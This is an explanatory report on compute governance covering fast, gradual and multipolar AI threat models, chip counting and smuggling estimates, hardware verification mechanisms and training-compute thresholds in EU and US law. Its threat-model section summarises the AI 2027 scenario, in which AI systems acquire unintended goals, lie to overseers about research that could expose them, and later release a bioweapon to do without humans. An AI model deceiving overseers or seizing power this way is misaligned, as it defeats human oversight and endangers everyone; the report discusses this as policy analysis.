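# Compute governance under fast, gradual and multipolar AI threat models

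## What compute governance is and three ways AI could cause catastrophe

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware to influence artificial intelligence. In this field, "compute" means both computation and the chips that supply it. Creating and running advanced AI takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, so anyone who can count those chips, attach conditions to their use or withhold them has some influence over which AI systems exist and who has them.

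Governments already do some of this. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of leading AI chips to Chinese organisations, and it has rewritten the rules several times since. The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but the government has since repealed it, according to an overview of the field by BlueDot, which provides introductory courses on AI. Whether measures like these would prevent a catastrophe depends a good deal on how it would happen, and people who worry about AI disagree about that.

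### Chips, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input. To answer a question, the model multiplies and adds these numbers billions of times for each word of output. An ordinary processor does a few of these calculations at a time, while an AI chip does thousands. Most AI chips descend from graphics processing units (GPUs), which were built to calculate every pixel on a screen. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), the founding statement of compute governance, dates the current era of AI from about 2010–2012, when researchers started to train neural networks on GPUs.

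Training sets the model's weights. The model predicts the next word of a text, software compares the prediction with the real word and adjusts the weights slightly, and this repeats across a vast body of writing. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, connected by fast cables into a single cluster. The total number of operations used in training is the model's training compute.

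Inference means running the model. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training did, perhaps a few dozen chips by Sastry and colleagues' estimate. But a popular model serves millions of people, so inference uses most of the world's AI chips. Sastry and colleagues collected estimates from before ChatGPT that inference made up 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business and 60% of the energy Google used for machine learning. Training also uses inference compute when developers run a model on tasks and then train it further on the results. Researchers use additional compute, called experiment compute, to test ideas for better models.

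Analysts measure compute in two units with similar names. FLOP is the total number of arithmetic operations, like kilometres driven, while FLOP/s is the number a chip or cluster performs each second, like kilometres per hour. Nvidia's H100, the standard reference chip, runs at about 10^15 FLOP/s. Because chips differ widely in speed, analysts usually convert a mixed stock of them into "H100-equivalents".

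Sastry and colleagues mention an Amazon cluster of 20,000 H100s, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the cluster's speed is 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Running at full speed, it would take 5 million seconds, or about 58 days, to reach the 10^26 operations in the old US order. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The same order also asked for reports of data-centre clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents. A cluster that size, at full speed, could perform 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

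Developers spend this much because a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises, so regularly that researchers call the pattern a "scaling law". Training compute for notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in the thirteen years before Sastry and colleagues wrote, doubling roughly every six months. Chip performance per dollar doubled only about every two years, so most of the growth came from buying more chips.

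### Why chips are easier to govern than the other ingredients

AI also needs data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is better to regulate than any of these because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is very concentrated.

AI compute is detectable mostly because of the buildings it needs. A large AI cluster fills a data centre the size of several football fields, needs permits and a grid connection, and can cost billions of dollars. An operator could avoid detection by putting the chips underground or inside some other industrial plant. Finding a data centre also doesn't show what its machines are doing, and most large data centres do ordinary computing unrelated to AI.

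Chips are what economists call "excludable", meaning that whoever holds them can keep other people from using them. The person who controls a chip can cut it off from the network, and two users can't have the same processing time. Algorithms are much harder to restrict because once a researcher publishes one, anybody can copy it almost for free. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

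Compute is also fairly simple to measure. An inspector can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and connection bandwidth. Nobody can measure talent this way, and the usual proxies, such as citation counts, favour older researchers and vary by field.

A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced AI chips. ASML, a Dutch company, makes all of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, a technology that took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, uses those machines to manufacture the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Nvidia designed more than 90% of data-centre GPUs when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A government with influence over these firms can therefore affect supply almost everywhere, at least until someone builds an alternative.

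Sastry and colleagues grade each ingredient on these properties. They rate compute "high" on all four and no other ingredient "high" on any. They rate the finished model, which is what might do harm, "low" for detectability. It is a file that thieves can copy and run with only a small amount of hardware. This is one reason they want rules on development as well as on use. The other is that some dangers don't grow with the number of users. A model that designs one new pathogen has done the damage even if few people had access to it.

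### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

The same authors sort the uses of compute governance into three capacities.

Visibility means knowing who is building and running advanced AI. A law that requires safety measures during training does little if the authorities can't tell that a training run is happening. Authorities could estimate a company's capabilities from public information, require reports from developers and cloud providers, or set up an international registry that tracks who owns each chip. Workload monitoring is more intrusive still, and tries to determine what a cluster is doing without exposing the customer's data. Training and inference look different from outside because a cluster that serves users needs constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

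Allocation means changing who gets compute. Export controls restrict rivals' access to it, while public programmes such as the US National AI Research Resource give it to academics who couldn't otherwise afford it. A government could also direct chips to defensive work, for example on cybersecurity or vaccines, so that protections are ready before the dangers arrive.

Enforcement means making people follow the rules. A cloud provider can cut off a customer who breaks them. Engineers have also proposed building limits into the hardware: chips that cannot join a cluster above a certain size, chips that a regulator can disable remotely, or clusters that start a risky training run only when several parties approve. BlueDot cautions that nobody has tested such mechanisms at scale.

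Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that these categories overlap, since denying chips to a company that broke the rules is both allocation and enforcement. They disagree among themselves about which of the ideas are desirable, and they worry about privacy and about giving too much power to whoever runs the system. They would exclude small-scale and consumer computing, so some dangerous but narrow AI, such as specialised military systems, would need other kinds of regulation.

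Two trends are making compute governance harder. Algorithms keep getting more efficient, so the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by BlueDot. Inference also matters more, because since 2024 developers have sold "reasoning models" that give better answers by computing for longer after the user asks. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists algorithmic progress among the most likely ways for governments to lose the ability to restrain AI, along with the spread of hardware and the release of catastrophically dangerous models.

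### The fast threat model

A threat model is an account of how harm comes about. In the fast threat model, catastrophe follows a sudden gain in AI capability, which probably happens inside one developer and comes from better software.

The best-known version is AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In early 2027, a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that takes over the company's programming, and its research speeds up fourfold. The next generation also replaces the researchers and raises the speedup to 25 times. By the end of the year, OpenBrain has AI that is far more capable than any human expert. Along the way, the systems have acquired goals that nobody intended, and they lie about the research that might expose them. The public is months behind what the company has in-house.

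In this scenario, a tool is useful only if it acts before the jump. At 25 times the normal pace, a quarterly report to a regulator would cover about six years' worth of ordinary progress. Much of the usual evidence would also be missing. If the gains come from software, the developer may not need to buy more chips (how far that is possible is disputed), so sales records would look normal. And if the model is only in internal deployment, meaning the company uses it without releasing it, there are no customers to notice anything.

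The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has proposed one such anticipatory tool. Its version of "pacing" would specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks, and at what level. If a developer passed that level, incentives would push it to move compute and staff from that research to other work, such as serving customers.

### The gradual threat model

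Here nothing jumps. Harm accumulates as institutions hand more of their work and decisions to AI, and no single event decides the outcome.

Suppose a retailer does well after letting an AI system choose its suppliers, then set its prices, then decide whom to hire. A competitor that requires human sign-off is slower and more expensive, and eventually it drops the requirement or closes. The same thing happens in banking, the media and government offices. The economy might look excellent throughout, but wages shrink as a share of it, and the government comes to depend on taxes from AI profits. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a state has little reason to care whether its citizens are represented, and that people could permanently lose their influence without any AI system having plotted against them.

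A tool for this scenario has to detect slow change across millions of users. No single purchase or query breaks a rule, and a regulator could not have prevented the outcome by stopping one training run. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, compares this kind of danger to greenhouse gases, where trivial individual emissions add up to a significant total. The tool has to track that total over years, and people have to agree beforehand on what level would be alarming. The scenario is contested, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) critiques the mechanisms that both of these accounts rely on.

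### The multipolar threat model

In the multipolar threat model, many states or firms have frontier AI, and the danger comes from competition or conflict between them, or from the weakest member of the group.

The essay *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes a scenario in which Countries A and B each build an AI system to watch foreign arsenals. Each country sets its system to retaliate with full force if it detects an attack, hoping to deter the other. Country A's system malfunctions and starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, humans in both countries control the button, but the war still happens because the faulty system gives them false information. Neither country wanted the war, but it was possible because they distrusted each other and used threats to deter threats.

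Competition can also do less visible damage. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team, describes how racing leaves developers less time for caution and for noticing signs of danger. It also warns about proliferation, since each additional actor capable of frontier work makes a joint pause harder to arrange. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are an obvious route to proliferation.

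In the multipolar case, a tool must bind actors who do not trust one another. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the problem for the United States and China: if the United States slows down alone, China is expected to carry on. Plan A, a proposal from the AI Futures Project, tries to solve this with a joint regime. As Rodriguez and Cox summarise it, each country would regulate its own companies and all of them could verify what the others were doing. Verification matters because suspicion is itself dangerous. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the Cold War "missile gap", when mistaken estimates of the Soviet arsenal created political pressure in Washington to build more American missiles.

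### Combinations

These three threat models can overlap. Fast and gradual describe the speed of events, while multipolar describes the number of parties, so a multipolar disaster can be fast or gradual. The essay with the two warring countries also describes a slow scenario, in which automated companies trade more and more among themselves until humans can no longer stop them.

A gradual build-up can also end suddenly. Kasirzadeh describes many smaller disruptions wearing down a society's resilience until a triggering event causes a collapse it can't recover from. AI 2027 includes all three threat models in one of its two endings. The capability jump happens inside a single company. Because of the race with China, the US government then puts the new AI to work throughout the military and among policymakers, and its advice is so good that people willingly hand over authority. The AI waits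 until it has enough robots to do without humans, then releases a bioweapon.

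## Locating and counting AI chips

A government can't limit AI compute, or tell whether a limit is working, unless it knows roughly where the chips are. Nobody keeps a complete register of them. The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that pieces them together from company accounts, customs records and satellite images. An official tracking system would follow each chip from the factory through its sales to a data centre, then check whether it is still there and how it is being used, with less evidence to rely on at each step.

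### At the factory

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 proposed ways of tracking and controlling chips by how close each is to working. One is a registry that would give each chip an identifier when it leaves the plant and record every later owner until the chip is destroyed, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. Ansari thinks this needs engineering work but no new science. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide made sub-14-nanometre-class chips, so there are few sites to monitor. Barnett also considers new production much easier to track than chips already sold.

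An identifier only helps if it stays with the chip, and a printed serial number may not. Allen's *Written Testimony* to the US House science committee cites a report by the news outlet The Information about smugglers who had sent servers to China. When they heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the servers' serial numbers and attached them to other machines. A "physical unclonable function", a circuit whose response depends on tiny manufacturing variations, might prevent this by giving each chip a fingerprint that is hard to copy. Ansari notes that its security and feasibility still need research.

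Without a registry, analysts estimate the number of AI chips from financial data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database combines the revenue of the big chip designers with prices, company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. Epoch AI is most confident about Nvidia, which discloses the most, and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips.

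Epoch AI estimates by this method that companies had sold 20.2 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, and that the world's stock tripled during that year. Growth has since slowed a little, to 2.6 times a year as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page. If that pace held for all of 2026, the stock would now be roughly 50 million, though this is an extrapolation.

A registry would also need to record each chip's speed. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined computing power of its quarterly shipments doubled, to 2 million H100-equivalents.

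### Following sales and resales

The first buyer of a chip is often a company that assembles servers. The chip designer's accounts record that sale but not where the server goes next, so tracing it involves some guesswork. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database uses analysts' estimates and press reports to estimate who owns the chips, but still lists a significant minority under "Other".

Known ownership of AI compute is very concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the owners aren't always the users. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's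 frontier lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they were using about 6.1 million, or 30% of all the chips sold by then. The individual figures are rough (Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million), but the leading developers clearly weren't using most of the world's AI compute.

Customs records suggest that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. An older dataset of AI supercomputers, which Epoch AI summarised in 2025, puts 75% of computing power in the United States and 15% in China. In that dataset, industry's share of computing power rose from about 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, so a government that wants to count chips now has to get the information from companies.

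Smuggling defeats this kind of record-keeping, because export controls give some buyers a strong reason to stay out of the records. US prosecutors have accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia's list of the company's sites accounted for only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 would have roughly the computing power of 111,000 H100s. Courts have not yet ruled on most such allegations.

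Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has the best current estimate of the total: 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, with a 90% confidence interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3% of the world's stock but roughly a third of China's. Epoch AI reached it from two directions:

- **Diversion.** Public allegations cover almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted these for false claims and for chips that never arrived, then scaled up on the assumption that reporters and investigators catch about a quarter of the traffic. The median result was 530,000.
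- **Resale.** Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median result was 700,000.

The two estimates roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but their inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and the true rate could be anything from 10% to 80%. The seller figures come mostly from journalists and from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for banned chips, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS itself called this data "patchy and likely unreliable". Two earlier estimates of total smuggling, from CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk, are in the same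 range as Epoch AI's. But ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement among the three adds little evidence.

Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Any government could make this comparison cheaply, but it can't show who has the chips, and smugglers could presumably learn to falsify both sets of forms.

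### Registering large clusters

The next step is to make owners declare any cluster above a certain size, as the 2023 US executive order did until the government revoked it in January 2025. The order covered clusters that exceeded its computing speed threshold and had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. Ansari sees this as evidence that reporting is practical to administer, but notes that nobody tested the reports against an owner who wanted to cheat.

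So a regulator needs a way to find clusters that aren't on the register. Large ones are hard to hide from satellites, mainly because they produce so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database describes how analysts start from news, permits or freshly cleared land, then look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count and measure the fans on the cooling units to estimate how much heat the site can shed, and therefore how much power its computers draw. They then divide that figure by the power needs of whatever chip the owner was probably buying at the time to estimate the number of chips.

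At a Google site in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. They think their power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. But when they mistook the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts, which is implausible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres, which can each hold tens of thousands of chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside.

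Electricity use is also a poor guide to computing power unless the analyst knows which chips a site uses. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis and the largest in the world, has 1.475 million H100-equivalents and draws 1,246 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) lists 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts for a site in Inner Mongolia. Huawei's chips therefore need about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing speed. An inspector who knew only Horinger's power draw and assumed it had the same chips as Colossus 2 would estimate that it had about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Power readings also can't distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often they would lead to false alarms.

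Epoch AI's database now covers 99 sites, which hold an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute (90% interval, 30% to 79%). It covered 26% in March 2026, and the increase came partly from a bigger search effort. The five largest sites have about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, perhaps a tenth of the world total. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Five companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, so they must own much of the half that Epoch AI can't see from above, and an American regulator could require them to list it. Smaller sites and foreign ones are harder to count. Epoch AI warns that it may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the old American reporting threshold, would need only about 85 megawatts at Colossus 2's efficiency, so it could be among those missed. Only three of the 86 sites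 in an earlier version of the database were Chinese, a shortage that Globaia's *The Build-out*, a map based on the same data, attributes to the limits of open sources.

### Confirming location and use

An inspector can visit a data centre and count its AI chips. Ansari rates inspections as deployable today, but they take a lot of labour and don't cover the time between visits. They can also fail. In one case in Epoch AI's smuggling database, a broker known as William arranged a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company. The order was large enough to trigger a compulsory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed, but Epoch AI still counts its 2,400 chips as diverted.

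Checking a chip's location remotely is cheaper than inspecting it in person. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. An owner can fake a greater distance by delaying the reply, but not a shorter one, and timings from several servers narrow the area. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough, at a cost of under $1 million over several years, and that the H100 already has suitable security hardware. The check might still fail if someone extracted the key and used it in a machine near the server. If a chip never replies, the regulator has to work out whether its owner has smuggled it, unplugged it or thrown it away.

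Confirming what a chip is doing is harder than locating or counting it. In cooperative data centres, software that monitors power draw, network traffic and processor activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Researchers haven't systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Nvidia's H100 has a "trusted execution environment", a sealed area that can sign a statement about the software inside it. Ansari reports that this feature did not yet work across many GPUs at once, so it could not be used to verify large training runs.

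The proposals for going further vary a great deal in maturity. These are Ansari's ratings, as of April 2026:

| Mechanism | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Secret keys, verified start-up software and signed status reports | On the H100 already | Weak against someone who can open the chip |
| Counters of operations performed | On the H100 already | Made for debugging, so easy to tamper with |
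| Location checks by signal delay | Near term, in software | Possible spoofing |
| Tamper-resistant metering | Needs research; no working prototype | Years of development |
| Off-switches and expiring licences | Needs research; no working prototype | Importing countries may refuse them |
| Built-in limits on joining a cluster | Speculative | Training over slower connections is improving |
| Training runs that need several parties' approval | Speculative | Nobody has settled who holds the keys |

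Metering would help regulators most, since a chip that reliably counted its own operations would make false reporting much harder. One design scatters up to 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, and its inventor calculates that they would take up less than 1% of the area. Ansari suspects they would have to be bigger to resist known attacks. Another design puts a separate processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything entering or leaving the AI chip and erases its secrets if someone breaks in. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters already in H100s, which Ansari recommends only if the chip's owner cooperates.

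These mechanisms don't have to be unbreakable. A company that wants to avoid paperwork will probably try to alter the software, and existing protections can make that expensive. A state could take chips apart in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands of chips would be impractical, and inspectors might notice the damage. Ansari worries more that a state could plant a backdoor at the factory, which would affect a whole production run. Time is a bigger obstacle than tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that such hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely.

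### How many missing chips matter

If someone trains a model on a hidden cluster for 90 days and the chips average 40% of their top speed, each H100 performs 10^15 operations per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds, or about 3 × 10^21 operations.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of the 20.2 million sold through 2025 | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 3 × 10^24 |
| 3,200 | 0.016% | 10^25 (the EU's threshold) |
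| 32,000 | 0.16% | 10^26 (the former US threshold) |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 3 × 10^26 |
| 660,000 | 3.3% | 2 × 10^27 |

These totals assume 16-bit arithmetic. At 8-bit precision, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses, an H100 runs about twice as fast, so every figure in the last column doubles.

A registry that found 99.9% of the AI chips sold through 2025 would still miss 20,000, enough for a training run six times the EU's threshold. Barnett makes the general point that the absolute number of untracked chips can matter even if a large share is easy to track.

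However, chips must be used together to perform very large computations. One Chinese vendor described typical orders of 200 or 300 chips, and 300 chips would perform about 10^24 operations in 90 days. The 660,000 smuggled chips are therefore very unlikely to be in one hidden cluster. The worrying cases involve large numbers of chips. If all of Megaspeed's missing hardware were in one place, it could perform more than 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days.

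The tolerable number of missing chips also shrinks as algorithms improve. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A model that takes 32,000 hidden chips today would take about 11,000 next year at the slow end and about 530 at the fast end.

### What tracking adds under each threat model

In the fast threat model, a chip count identifies the few companies where a sudden jump in AI capabilities could happen and the buildings a government would need to reach in an emergency. It gives almost no warning of a jump that comes from software, because the chips would be the same before and after. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and a change in that split wouldn't show up in any chip registry. Metering might reveal the change, but the hardware for it takes more than five years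 to develop and spread, which is too late if a takeover happens in two years.

Tracking chips helps least against gradual harm. Total compute roughly limits how much work AI can do, but Epoch AI finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year while raw compute grew 2.6 times. A regulator who watched only the chip count would therefore underestimate the change. Ownership data also doesn't distinguish harmless uses from worrying ones. Google and Meta use a lot of AI compute to choose which posts and adverts people see, and Epoch AI can't tell how that compares with their other uses.

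Tracking chips matters most, and is hardest to do well, when many states and firms have frontier hardware. Barnett warns that governments might stockpile chips before a ban or refuse to let anyone count those at military sites. Even an honest government would have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips. A public estimate of a site such as Horinger helps a little because it gives both sides a figure to discuss, but it can't rule out an undiscovered second site.

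The best argument for tracking is that other measures depend on it. Export controls, for example, are hard to enforce when chips can't be traced after the first sale. Tracking is also much easier to start early. If a registry opened at the end of 2026 and the stock kept growing 2.6 times a year, the chips sold before it opened would be only 15% of the total two years later. That would still be around 50 million chips. Most would be in big data centres, where inspectors could register them late, but hiding one in every 1,500 would be enough for a run of 10^26 operations.

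## Setting a training-compute threshold and revising it as algorithms improve

A chip registry shows who could carry out a very large training run, while a compute threshold imposes legal duties on any developer who uses more than a set number of operations to train a model. Regulators can estimate the number of operations fairly well. Picking a threshold that will still make sense in two years is harder, because developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute.

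### Estimating the compute in a run

Most estimates of training compute use the formula C = 6 × N × D, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data. The 6 is there because training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

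Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below the 10^26 FLOP that American states use.

An auditor can check a figure like this against the hardware. Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, which together perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second at 40% of their top speed. At that rate, the run should have taken about 69 days. A large mismatch between the two calculations would be worth investigating.

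For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the parameters used per token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. With 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An official who entered the full parameter count would get 6 × 10^25 FLOP and wrongly put the model over the EU's threshold.

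Regulators rely on developers to calculate these totals honestly. Ansari points out that neither the EU nor the United States has set up an independent technical way to verify them.

### What happens above the threshold

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, the European Commission presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and treats it as a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

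California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer", and one with more than $500 million in annual revenue is a "large frontier developer" with extra duties. New York adopted nearly the same definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

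| Law | Who is covered | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Models above 10^25 FLOP, or designated by the Commission | Evaluate the model, test it against attacks, reduce risks, report serious incidents, guard against theft |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 | Publish a transparency report on release; report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| California SB 53 | The same, with revenue above $500 million | Also publish and follow a safety framework; send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use |
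| New York RAISE Act | The same two tiers | Much the same, but report incidents within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement |

*AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (The Star, 2025) is the source for the EU duties in the table, which have applied since August 2025. None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training.

The American laws have a gap for smaller companies. New York's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so a start-up that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations would have duties but would not face those fines. California's legislature warned in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

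### How quickly a capability gets cheaper

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by choosing a level of performance and tracking how much compute developers need to reach it. The best-known estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They fitted a formula in which a model's errors decrease as it gets more parameters and data, and represented better methods as yearly growth in the effective amount of both. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports their finding that the required compute halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency increases by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three.

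The same comparison includes an estimate based on the price of running open-weight models. The price of achieving a fixed score on a science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year, after removing the effect of better hardware. The two methods use quite different data, so their agreement is some evidence for a figure of around three.

Ho now suspects that algorithmic progress is faster. In an Epoch AI newsletter, he gives a best guess of 10 times a year for all training, including the later stages that the 2024 study left out, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He acknowledges that the evidence is weak. His earlier study wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and one critic calculated that correcting this might reduce the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

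Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI, 2025) gives the highest estimates of algorithmic progress. For each of a range of scores on an index of AI benchmarks, he found the models that had reached that score with less compute than any before them. He then used the slope of that record to estimate how fast the compute needed to reach the score was falling. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the weighted average was about a 60-fold reduction per year, and the median was 16-fold.

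The individual slopes ranged from 2× to 30,000× per year, and some rested on only two or three models. In the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a critic suggested that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3, which he considered inefficient, were driving the result. Scher removed both and got an average of 44× and a median of 16×, so the median looks more robust. The objection that developers may have tuned later models to the benchmarks is harder to answer. Scher's forecast for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

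Other research suggests that algorithmic progress depends on how much compute a developer has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from a small language model one at a time. Most had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. If their effects multiplied, these improvements and the change of network design described below should together have cut compute by a factor of 21.7, but the measured factor was 7.9.

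The researchers then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage was about 8 times at one level of performance and 29 times at a more demanding one. Extending the trend to the scale of notable models in 2023 gives an advantage of 352 times. Adding other improvements brought the total gain since 2012 to 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, the transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and data accounted for 88% of that gain. Both help more at larger scales. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain over the same period might have been only 20 times.

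If this is right, developers with small budgets have gained much less from better algorithms than the headline figures suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses numbers from an earlier version of the study, in which efficiency rose between 2017 and 2025 by a factor of 21,400 for developers whose compute kept growing, and by a factor of 155 at a constant 10^18 FLOP. But the evidence is thin, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the figures for frontier models are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude.

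| Estimate | What it measures | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Initial training of language models, 2012–2023 | About 3× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Named improvements, 2012–2023, excluding better data | 2.1× |
| MIRI | Matching earlier models' benchmark scores, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |
| Epoch AI newsletter | Best guess for all training | 10× (2× to 50×) |

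Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher distinguishes the rate at which others catch up with an existing capability from the rate at which better algorithms advance the frontier. Followers can train on a leader's outputs (distillation) and already know the goal is achievable. Scher's figures also include gains from better data, unlike those of Gundlach and colleagues. Ho thinks data explains most of the recent gains.

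The catch-up rate matters more for a threshold, because the concern is that someone will reproduce a known dangerous capability in a training run too small to report. A regulator should therefore plan for a rate faster than threefold a year and treat 60-fold a year as a bad case.

### How a fixed threshold wears away

Suppose that a dangerous capability requires 10^26 FLOP of training compute today. If the required compute falls by a factor of r each year, it reaches 10^25 FLOP after log 10 ÷ log r years. The last column below assumes a 90-day run at 40% of top speed, as in the earlier calculation for hidden clusters.

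| Fall per year | Time to reach 10^25 | Cost after two years | H100s needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | 3.1 years | 2.3 × 10^25 | 7,300 |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 |
| 10× | 1 year | 10^24 | 320 |
| 60× | 7 months | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 |

If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, legislators can revise a law once or twice before the compute needed for the capability falls below the EU's threshold. If it grows tenfold each year, a single order from a Chinese grey-market vendor could supply enough compute after two years. The bottom row is probably too pessimistic, since nobody has shown that such a rate can continue for two years, but even a few months of it would outpace most legislatures.

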